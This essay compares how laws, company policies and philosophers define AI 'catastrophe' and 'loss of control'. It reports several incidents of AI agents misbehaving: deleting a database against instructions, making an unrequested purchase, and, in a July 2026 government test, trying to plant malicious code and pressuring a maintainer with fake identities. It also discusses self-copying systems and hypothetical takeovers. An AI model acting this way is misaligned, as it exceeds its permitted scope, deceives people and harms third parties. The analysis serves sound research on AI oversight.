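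Väyrynen offers "painful" as a counterexample. Suppose one day brings long, mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain. Which day is more painful depends on how people weigh duration against intensity, and new circumstances may change the weighting. Yet Väyrynen argues that "painful" is not evaluative in meaning, because someone who denied that pain is bad might be mistaken but would not be misusing the word. "Money" is similar, since textbooks define it as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and these functions can conflict.

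Väyrynen concludes that such disputes can arise because a word has several dimensions, whether or not it is evaluative. This fits "loss of control", which is mostly descriptive but still open to dispute. It also means the table can't show which of the three terms include a value judgment in their meaning.

Values can still affect how people weigh the dimensions. Doctors who are short of painkillers may have to decide which of two patients has the more painful condition. They might give duration more weight because chronic pain does more damage to a patient's life. That is a value judgment about how to apply "painful", but it isn't part of the word's meaning. A regulator makes the same kind of judgment when deciding whether stopping an AI system matters more than steering it.

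### One concept or two?

People who disagree about a word may share a concept but have rival conceptions of it (different views of what it requires). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a father who tells his children to treat others fairly. The father has his own view of fairness, but he wants them to do what is actually fair, even if they convince him that his view was wrong. People may also use one word for two different concepts, in which case they may not be disagreeing.

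It is hard to say where one concept ends and another begins, so when two people apply a word by very different standards, we need a reason to think they share a concept. Gallie's answer was that they share an exemplar. *Philosophy, politics and contestability* (2010) argues that the general thesis of essential contestability violates plausible constraints on what it takes to possess a concept.

To test whether a dispute is only about definitions, one can give each speaker a separate word and see whether they still disagree. Suppose an engineer says that her company lost control of its model last week, and a policy analyst says that nobody has ever lost control of an AI model. She means that a chatbot got round a safety rule, and he means that no system has become impossible to shut down. If she says "bypass" and he says "takeover", they may find that they agree.

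Separate words would not end the disagreement between the observers of the parliament's vote. They could easily agree that it was a permanent loss of power and that the people consented to it. They would still disagree about whether it was an exercise of self-government or the end of it, and each would have to answer the other's evidence. If the next generation asked for its powers back and the AI systems refused, the refusal should trouble the observer who approved of the vote and might reasonably persuade someone who was undecided.

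People also argue about definitions because something else depends on them, as emergency money does in the dispute over the threshold for "catastrophe". Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, observed that most attempts to redefine "security" were really about government priorities, such as how much attention to give the environment or epidemics. Welch, in *Security*, calls the word "poorly theorized and over-contested". By contrast, Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, attributes the many definitions of medical professionalism to the concept's structure rather than to a failure to define it.

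"Loss of control" is more like "security". Companies and campaigners who want different definitions of it would make more progress by discussing directly which incidents companies should have to report.

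## How bad must an outcome be to count as a catastrophe?

Legislators, companies and forecasters have mostly dealt with the vagueness of "catastrophe" by choosing a number. Their numbers differ by a factor of millions.

California's SB 53 sets one of the lowest thresholds, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same threshold. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

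OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company set this bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and in May 2026 it still called the policy the foundation of its approach to them (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that killed 500 people would far exceed the first threshold but fall well short of the second.

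Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number for how bad a catastrophe must be. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles the legal thresholds in separate documents. Its benchmark for new chemical and biological weapons is an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

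Academic thresholds are much higher. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) notes that definitions of a global catastrophe tend to focus on a large loss of human life, such as 10% of humanity. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project, set its threshold at the death of 10% of humanity within five years. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set a lower threshold. They counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, and didn't specify where between those levels the threshold lies.

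| Threshold | People | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property only | Single incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property only | Single incident |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 dead | More than $1 billion, property only | Single incident |
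| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions, any economic damage | None given |
| Anthropic | No number | No number | None given |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | None given |
| Persuasion Tournament | 10% of humanity dead | None | Five years |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times California's figure. The gap in money is smaller, since $10 trillion is 10,000 times $1 billion.

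Much of the difference between thresholds comes from what people use them for. California's threshold mostly determines what developers must write down and report, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a low threshold does little harm. Forecasters who want to know whether humanity will survive the century need a much higher one, and they can use it without disagreeing with the legislators, because an event that kills 51 people has little bearing on their question.

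### Which losses count

Anyone who writes a threshold also has to decide which deaths and losses to count, and these decisions can matter more than the number.

Take the AI system that ran a region's power grid and failed in a heatwave, and suppose that 4,000 people died. That is 80 times California's figure, but the failure would probably fall outside the definition. In the copy of SB 53 held by AGORA, a database of AI laws, the incident must also involve an advanced model doing one of three things:

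- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that simply makes a terrible mistake does none of these things. The legislature also excluded risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a lawful military strike that relied on a model would not count, no matter how many people it killed.

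Both states count damage to tangible and intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. If a model's actions reduced the value of the stock market by $3 trillion and caused no other damage, neither law would count any of that loss.

The period matters too. Ten unconnected attacks that killed 40 people each would leave 400 dead without any single incident reaching California's threshold. A harm that slowly killed 10% of humanity over 50 years would not meet the tournament's five-year test.

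Whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe also depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Countries have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, but estimates of excess deaths, which subtract the number expected without a pandemic from the actual total, are at least twice as high. On deaths alone, COVID-19 falls in the gap that Bostrom and Ćirković left open if we use the reported figure, but it is a global catastrophe if we use excess deaths.

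A baseline can also make an event look less serious. Suppose an AI system that dispatches ambulances makes an error that kills 60 people, in a year when it saved 500 others who would have died with human dispatchers. Most people would still count 60 deaths, just as nobody subtracts the lives saved by air ambulances from the toll of a plane crash. But someone deciding whether to keep the system would want the net figure.

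The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, so it falls well short of the 10% threshold. Excluding it makes sense if the worry is whether civilisation could recover, but much less sense if the badness of a catastrophe depends on how many people it kills. In that case, a death shouldn't count for less when the world's population is larger, as it does under a percentage threshold.

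### The price of a casualty

The California definition counts either 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. This implies a value of $20 million per casualty, whether the casualty is a death or a serious injury.

An earlier draft of California's bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people alongside the same $1 billion, or $10 million per casualty, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also started at 100 casualties and $1 billion, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. Both legislatures later lowered the casualty threshold, which doubled the implied dollar value of a casualty, although they may only have wanted to cover smaller incidents.

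The other thresholds imply very different dollar values per casualty. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures work out at $1 million per death. If OpenAI's "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, its policy implies $100 million per casualty. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts all economic damage and California counts only property damage, but OpenAI's figure is still 100 times Bostrom and Ćirković's.

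The drafters may well have intended the two figures as separate thresholds, either of which is enough to show that something has gone badly wrong, and not as a price per casualty. But separate thresholds produce strange results for events close to the line. A cyberattack that kills exactly 50 people, injures nobody else and destroys exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold, since each requires "more than" the stated amount. Yet at $20 million per casualty, the deaths alone are equivalent to $1 billion, so the total loss is twice the threshold. An attack that seriously injures 51 people, all of whom recover, and damages no property would qualify.

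A combined score would fix this. An official could divide the casualties by 50, divide the damage by $1 billion, add the results and count anything above 1. The first attack would then score 2 and the second 1.02. But legislators who adopted this formula would have to publicly defend treating one casualty as equal to $20 million in damage, which they can avoid by keeping two separate thresholds joined by "or".

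The formula would still miss some losses entirely. Suppose a model evades its developer's control, takes over a country's voting system and news media, and keeps one government in office permanently, without injuring anyone or damaging any property. Evading control is one of the three kinds of conduct on California's list, but the takeover would score zero even if 40 million people could no longer change their government.

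To include the takeover, someone would have to add a third term to the formula and decide how many casualties a lost vote is worth. People who agree on everything that happened could choose very different weights, depending on how much they value self-government. A law on AI safety can reasonably leave elections to other laws, but that doesn't show that the takeover wasn't a catastrophe.

### Existential catastrophe

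Philosophers who study the very worst outcomes call them "existential catastrophes" and have usually included a value judgment in the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the main definitions.

The simplest possible definition of a catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will become unable to support life, so only premature extinction should count. Greaves also argues that if humans evolved into another species that lived just as well, nothing terrible would have happened. The amended definition is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

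This still leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. After a nuclear war, a small population might survive at subsistence level and never rebuild. A totalitarian government might use advanced technology to rule the world permanently and keep most people in misery.

The best-known definitions cover these cases by referring to potential. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one in which intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or suffers the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction because extinction destroys that potential.

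If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, humanity could keep all its potential under a lasting worldwide dictatorship, which seems wrong. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of being overthrown, so the best future is still possible. Ord also considers defining potential as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves replies that many of the outcomes people fear are frightening because people probably won't act well.

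Greaves prefers to define the catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is an average of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where E is the expected value before the event, E(C) is the expected value given the event, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The letter α stands for the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and regards this leeway as a good thing because the concept itself is vague.

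Suppose extinction has a value of 0, humanity's present prospects are worth 100, and life under the dictatorship is worth 5. If overthrowing the dictatorship would restore the value to 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. Humanity has lost 94% of what it would lose by going extinct, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%.

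The formula is less useful for the comfortable case. Someone who cares only about how well people live might value that future at 95 or even 120, while someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes a future worth having might value it at 30. If α is 50%, the second person will call it an existential catastrophe and the first will not, even if they agree on every probability.

### When would anyone know?

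The definition could instead refer to the value that humanity actually loses. If rebels overthrew the dictatorship after 20 years, it would then not have been an existential catastrophe. Under the expected-value definition, it would still have been one, and the rebels' victory would be what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly improves humanity's prospects.

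Under the actual-value definition, investigators could not establish whether an existential catastrophe had happened until the rest of history had played out. The definition could also count small actions as existential catastrophes, because they can have huge and unpredictable consequences. If helping a stranger across the road changed who was born later, and one of those people founded the dictatorship, then helping the stranger would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and it gives no one a reason not to help strangers.

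The expected-value definition lets people reach a verdict sooner, but they have to say whose probabilities they are using. Greaves's preferred version uses the probabilities that a given person's evidence supports at a given time. Two people with the same values could therefore reach different verdicts on the same event if they have different evidence.

Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and the public finds out ten years later. Greaves asks what difference an event itself would make to the world, so the takeover counts as the catastrophe. The discovery is only evidence of the takeover and changes almost nothing, because the dictatorship was already permanent. A careless version of the definition would count the discovery as the catastrophe, because that is when everyone's expectations collapse.

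A similar difficulty arises when everyone already knows about the takeover. Their probabilities already take it into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower the expected value. The definition therefore seems to imply that it wasn't a catastrophe. One solution is to use the evidence that people had just before the event. A panel asked in 2040 whether an existential catastrophe happened in 2035 would then have to reconstruct what it was reasonable to expect in 2034.

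### Fewer people or different people

Suppose climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support from 10 billion to 2 billion. The decline is gradual, nobody dies early, and everyone who is born lives as well as people would have without the change.

Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Totalists add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so they put the loss at about 80% of the future's value. That counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50%, but not if it is 90%. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. The missing 8 billion people never exist, so it is hard to say whom the change has harmed.

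The same disagreement applies to extinction. Suppose everyone becomes infertile and the last generation lives long and happily. Totalists would see this as an enormous loss. Greaves thinks it is less clear what a person-affecting view implies. On other views, extinction could even be preferable, either because preventing suffering matters much more than happiness or because the harm humans do to other animals also counts.

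The formula works badly under these views because it uses extinction as the benchmark. If extinction would be only slightly bad, then E − E(X) is small and ordinary misfortunes count as existential catastrophes. If extinction would be an improvement, E − E(X) is negative, and an event that changes nothing meets the definition. Greaves acknowledges that the approach works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who reject this assumption would need a different benchmark. They may still want the concept, since many of them would call a permanent totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe.

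Definitions also disagree about whether replacing humans with something else counts as a catastrophe. For example, AI systems could gradually take over the Earth while humans have fewer and fewer children, until the last human dies peacefully in old age.

| Criterion | If the AI systems are sentient and flourish | If they are not sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
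| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Bostrom's loss of potential | No catastrophe if the development is desirable | Catastrophe unless something desirable can follow |
| Loss of most expected value | No catastrophe if their lives are as valuable as ours would have been | Catastrophe unless they create other beings that flourish |
| 10% of humanity killed within five years | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

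The last column's qualification about creating other beings comes from Greaves. An AI system with no feelings could still fill the universe with creatures that have feelings.

Bostrom has written, as Cremer and Kemp note, that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. This view can reverse the usual judgment of which outcomes are bad. It might be a disaster if humanity survived forever in its present form, and a success if enhanced descendants replaced it.

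The columns of the table differ on whether the AI successors are sentient. That looks like a question of fact, but researchers have no agreed way to answer it. Even if they had one, people could still disagree about whether the outcome was a catastrophe. Greaves judges outcomes impartially, and so gives human lives no priority over equally good lives of another kind. Someone who cares about humanity in particular, as people care about their own families, could accept that the successors are happy and still regard the end of humanity as the worst thing that ever happened.

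### Taking out the value words

The disagreements come from words like "value" and "desirable", and a definition could leave those words out. Greaves reports that Ord and Cotton-Barratt saw possible advantages in doing so. Scientists often avoid openly evaluative terms, so a descriptive definition might make it easier for them to discuss existential risk. It would also work differently when people disagree about values.

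Greaves doubts that either point is decisive. Scientists can keep "existential catastrophe" as a value-laden term, use it to decide which events matter most, and then study those events in descriptive terms. A descriptive definition also wouldn't resolve disagreements about values. People who use an evaluative definition agree that existential catastrophes are very bad but disagree about which events count. Switching to a descriptive definition would settle which events count, but people would then disagree about how bad those events are.

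The first arrangement is much better for resolving a claim, though, because a forecaster needs people to agree on whether the event happened, even if they disagree about how bad it was.

Greaves explains that people who replace evaluative wording with a description choose one that they believe picks out the important cases, and that this belief depends on their values and their expectations about the world. Someone with different values may think the description fails to pick out those cases. California's definition, for example, covers most of what matters to a person who thinks the main dangers of AI are mass death and destruction, but very little of what matters to a person who worries more about tyranny.

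Descriptive wording usually narrows a definition too. Greaves gives the example of requiring that the loss be permanent. If a sadist created an astronomical number of people this century, all living in constant torture, and the world returned to normal by 2200, the loss would be as great as extinction, given enough victims. A definition that required permanence would exclude this case. Greaves thinks the exclusion might be worthwhile, because nobody expects this to happen and the simpler picture helps people focus on realistic dangers. But it would be a serious mistake if the unrealistic case turned out to be possible after all.

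Greaves finds that only the extinction-based definitions of existential catastrophe are purely descriptive, and considers them too narrow. Even these definitions contain the word "premature". Deciding when extinction would be premature seems to require a value judgment, though a forecaster could avoid this by naming a date.

### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp think the value-laden definitions have damaged the study of existential risk. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian" outlook, which combines total utilitarianism, the hope that technology will take people beyond their present biology, and an overriding concern for the far future. Few people hold all three views, but Cremer and Kemp argue that these views shaped the standard definitions.

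Their most striking example is that Bostrom lists a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as a type of existential catastrophe. It follows that if people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years without major new technology, this would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which many people would find absurd.

Ord's definition looks more neutral than Bostrom's because it leaves open what humanity's potential is. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They also think Ord's neutral wording hides a preference for advanced technology and expansion into space, which Bostrom at least states openly. Finally, they complain that terms like "drastic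 destruction" are too vague for researchers to check each other's risk assessments, since nobody has said how drastic the destruction must be.

Cremer and Kemp propose that some researchers study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are, while others study which futures are good and how bad extinction would be. They accept that risk analysis will always involve some value judgments, but they think nearly everyone could agree that extinction is an outcome to avoid.

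The best reply to Cremer and Kemp's proposal is that studying only extinction and mass death still requires a judgment that those outcomes are the most worth studying. It would also leave out a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kept everyone alive, which people with very different values would want to prevent. They partly anticipate this objection by suggesting that researchers could begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. That is close to Greaves's advice to use the value-laden concept to choose the events and then study each one descriptively.

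The reply defends the concept but not the practice of putting a single probability on it. Ord has estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, an estimate that Cremer and Kemp say journalists repeatedly mistake for the chance of extinction. Two researchers could agree on the probability of every possible future and still give different answers to Ord's question because they disagree about which futures would be catastrophes. They could avoid this by publishing separate probabilities for extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent dictatorship, and letting readers decide which of these count as catastrophes.

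## At what point have people lost control of AI?

Legislators defined "catastrophe" by a number of deaths, but most definitions of "loss of control" describe an ability that people no longer have. These definitions differ on how much of that ability people must lose, whether they can get it back, and whether anyone has to be harmed.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The Code's definition refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

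The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the science, uses a stricter definition, in which people have lost control only if AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaced the second condition with a requirement that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible".

A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has a much looser definition of loss of control. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, such as operating beyond the intended scope or subverting a shutdown mechanism, and any one of them is enough. Acting contrary to instructions is also on the list, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would seem to qualify.

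| Definition | How much control must people lose? | Must it be hard to regain? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | All of it | Yes, with no clear path back | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | All of it | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No |
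| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Very little | No | Unclear |

### How reliable does control have to be?

AI systems have already ignored directions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding system that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

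If "reliably" means nearly always, the EU definition covers all three. Stix and colleagues think the drafters can't have intended this, because the Code uses "systemic risk" only for risks with a significant impact on the European market. That is a good argument about which incidents the Code is for, but an engineer still can't use it to work out how often a model may ignore an instruction before control is no longer reliable.

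The word "or" in the EU definition is also ambiguous. Someone who has "lost the ability to read or write" can do neither. If the definition is read the same way, people have lost control only when they have lost all three abilities, so a model that ignores every instruction is still under control if its operators can switch it off. Stix and colleagues assume that losing one ability is enough.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Prediction is a demanding test. The programmers of a chess engine can't predict its moves (if they could, they would play as well as it does), but they can predict that it will win and can turn it off whenever they like.

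Uuk and colleagues also examined the evidence that AI systems have properties that would make them hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. They graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically enough. It would be wrong, for example, to release a self-copying system onto the internet to find out whether people can stop it.

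### Getting control back

Suppose an AI system copies itself onto thousands of servers, and for a month nobody can see how to remove it. Then an engineer finds a flaw that lets her delete every copy in an afternoon. Under the 2025 definition, people had lost control during that month, because they had no clear path to regaining it. Under the 2026 definition, they arguably never lost control, because regaining it turned out to be easy.

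It is hard to show that regaining control is impossible. People can prove they could regain control by doing it, but a failed attempt may only mean they haven't yet found the right method. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that even after an apparent success, a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices and could start again once people relax.

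The phrase "extremely costly" raises a different problem, because the cost of stopping an AI system depends on more than the system's behavior. Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 definition to plan emergency responses. The most drastic include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. An AI system might behave identically in two countries, each of which could stop it only by cutting off electricity for a month. If one country has generators in every hospital and the other would lose thousands of patients, only the second might count as having lost control. The number of deaths that would make a shutdown "extremely" costly is partly vague, but it also depends on what people think is worth sacrificing to stop the system.

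Gruetzemacher notes that a permanent loss of control wouldn't always lead to catastrophe, though it would probably lead to a worse future than people could otherwise have had.

### Does anyone have to get hurt?

Barrett and colleagues, who apply methods from safety engineering, report that most writers treat loss of control of AI as a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail on an empty road has lost control of the car even if it rolls to a stop. On this view, investigators can establish that people lost control without first judging the consequences. But they also describe Francesca Gomez's view that losing control of AI is a psychological harm in itself, which people should prevent regardless of its other consequences.

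Some definitions do mention consequences. One from the research organisation RAND, quoted by Stix and colleagues, requires that inadequate oversight lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is ambiguous about whether harm is required. The last item on its list is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies the first six kinds of behaviour must also be harmful to humanity, which would exclude the 600-word answer. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence.

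### What Apollo Research found in the literature

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of "loss of control", so they tried to infer what researchers mean by it from the scenarios researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for detailed accounts of how an AI system could cause some outcome. Few of the works used the phrase, so they counted a scenario if it fitted any of four definitions, including those from the EU Code, the 2025 report and the senators. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

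Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two are engineered pandemics and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The reviewers placed the scenarios on a graph by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then distinguished three degrees:

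- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. None of the 12 scenarios falls here, and the reviewers don't count it as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Eight scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

The line between the first two degrees is at $1.4 billion, not far from the $1 billion in California's SB 53. The reviewers set it by adjusting a figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Its threshold for earthquakes and floods was only $100 million, but using that figure instead would make no difference to the 12 scenarios, since the least costly comes to about $30 billion.

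Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of scenarios that do little damage that "loss of control" doesn't cover minor events. This inference seems hasty to me, because people who write about the future dangers of AI have little reason to describe a deleted database in detail, whether or not they would call it loss of control. The reviewers' own survey of other industries is also evidence against the inference, since American car-safety regulators use "loss of control" for a vehicle that slides off its driver's intended path.

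### Putting a price on lost control

Money is a reasonable rough measure of severity, because worse disasters usually cost more. Stix and colleagues also use it to measure persistence, reasoning that damage usually mounts the longer a disaster lasts. But they use the same cost estimate for both, so a scenario that scores high on one axis must score high on the other.

This gives strange results for a system that is harmless but unstoppable. If an AI system spread across the internet and did nothing else, and nobody could ever remove it, it would meet the EU definition and those in both international reports. But because it would cause very little damage, it would be near the bottom of the graph for persistence, even though it would last forever.

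The top of the scale is $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about $67,000 each, or about 1/300 of the $20 million per casualty implied by California's thresholds. Stix and colleagues needed an upper limit and could find no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature. They call their boundary illustrative and don't suggest that a life is worth $67,000. They also accept that measures of health or wellbeing might work better than money.

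Two other choices affect the result more. The reviewers considered only bad outcomes, and they left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. Both exclusions make sense for a guide meant to help governments prepare for emergencies. But the comfortable case might well be richer than the present, so it would look like a gain when measured in money. Someone who values self-government above prosperity could object that the graph leaves out the most complete loss of control imaginable.

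### Control over what?

These definitions all concern control of AI systems, but Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think people care more about whether they can still get what they want. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and success through luck, such as winning the lottery.

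On this account, people need four things to be in control:

- They can set goals and change them later.
- They can observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems working for them have compatible goals.

This definition can give a different answer from the others. If a government switched off the AI system that ran its country's food supply and then couldn't feed anyone, it would have kept control of the AI but lost control of the food supply. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining or seeking it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with fake evidence made by AI, which could stop judges from doing their job.

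Whether people have lost control depends on whose goals count. When an Air Canada chatbot offered discounts that the company's policy didn't allow, the airline didn't achieve its goal, but a customer who wanted a cheap ticket might have been pleased. The answer also depends on the level at which control is judged. A family in the comfortable case may be able to choose its home, work and friends but have no way to change the law. Chin and colleagues would say that the family has control at one level and not at another, which is more informative than a single yes or no. But judging whether "humanity" has lost control still requires deciding which level matters most, and people who value private life will choose differently from people who value politics.

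Chin and colleagues let what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals. This is sensible for a general theory, since a 95% success rate might be fine for office equipment and terrible for a nuclear reactor. But it also means that people can appear to regain control by lowering their goals. If citizens stop hoping to influence the law and aim only to enjoy their leisure time, they may achieve all their goals. The requirement that people can change their goals helps here, because citizens who later wanted political power back would find that they couldn't get it, but it helps less if AI systems have made sure that they never want it.

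### Is losing control bad?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, objects to the assumption that control of AI is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over another person can be terrible, as in slavery. If some AI systems turned out to be persons, complete control over them might be similarly wrong. Another philosopher, Vacek, replies that limited but considerable control over AI would still be desirable.

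Too much obedience can also be dangerous. Uuk and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that a system that follows orders literally is unsafe because people often give orders they haven't thought through. A system that interprets orders sensibly is safer, but its operators have given up some control over what it does.

These objections are a reason to keep harm out of the definition of losing control, so that people can agree on what happened before they argue about whether it was bad. The objections don't make it harder to establish whether people have lost control.

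### A test case from July 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused.

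AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. No one had told them not to deceive outsiders, either. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert. It found no real-world harm from the behaviour.

| Definition | Had people lost control? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the reading | Staff couldn't reliably direct the agents but could shut them down |
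| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | No | Staff had a clear way to stop the agents |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Stopping them was quick and cheap |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, unless it requires harm | The agents went beyond the intended scope |
| Uuk and colleagues | Probably | The agents didn't interpret the task as people would expect |
| Stix and colleagues | No, only a deviation | The damage was far below $1.4 billion |
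| Chin and colleagues | Partly, for up to three days | Staff could intervene but didn't know they needed to |

The EU verdict depends partly on how often agents must misbehave before directing them becomes unreliable. They misbehaved in ten runs, 8% of the total, but nine of those involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 runs.

The classification by Stix and colleagues depends heavily on luck. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If a tired volunteer had approved the code and it had spread to enough companies, the damage might have passed $1.4 billion, and the same behaviour could have counted as a bounded loss of control.

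It is still uncertain when the agents understood that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. What the model believed matters a great deal for deciding how far to trust it, but wouldn't change any verdict in the table, because none of the definitions depends on the model's beliefs.

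### Vagueness or values?

Most of the disagreement in the table has little to do with values. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI and someone who wants to build it faster can both see that AISI's staff stopped the agents, so they should agree that the incident doesn't meet the 2025 definition. The doubt about the EU definition comes from the words "reliably" and "or", and its drafters could remove that doubt by choosing a failure rate and rewriting the sentence.

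They would find it harder to choose the rate without making a value judgment. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition will lead to false alarms and make the public sceptical of the real danger. A strict definition may apply only when it is too late to do anything. People who disagree about which mistake is worse will want different definitions, even if they would apply any given definition in the same way.

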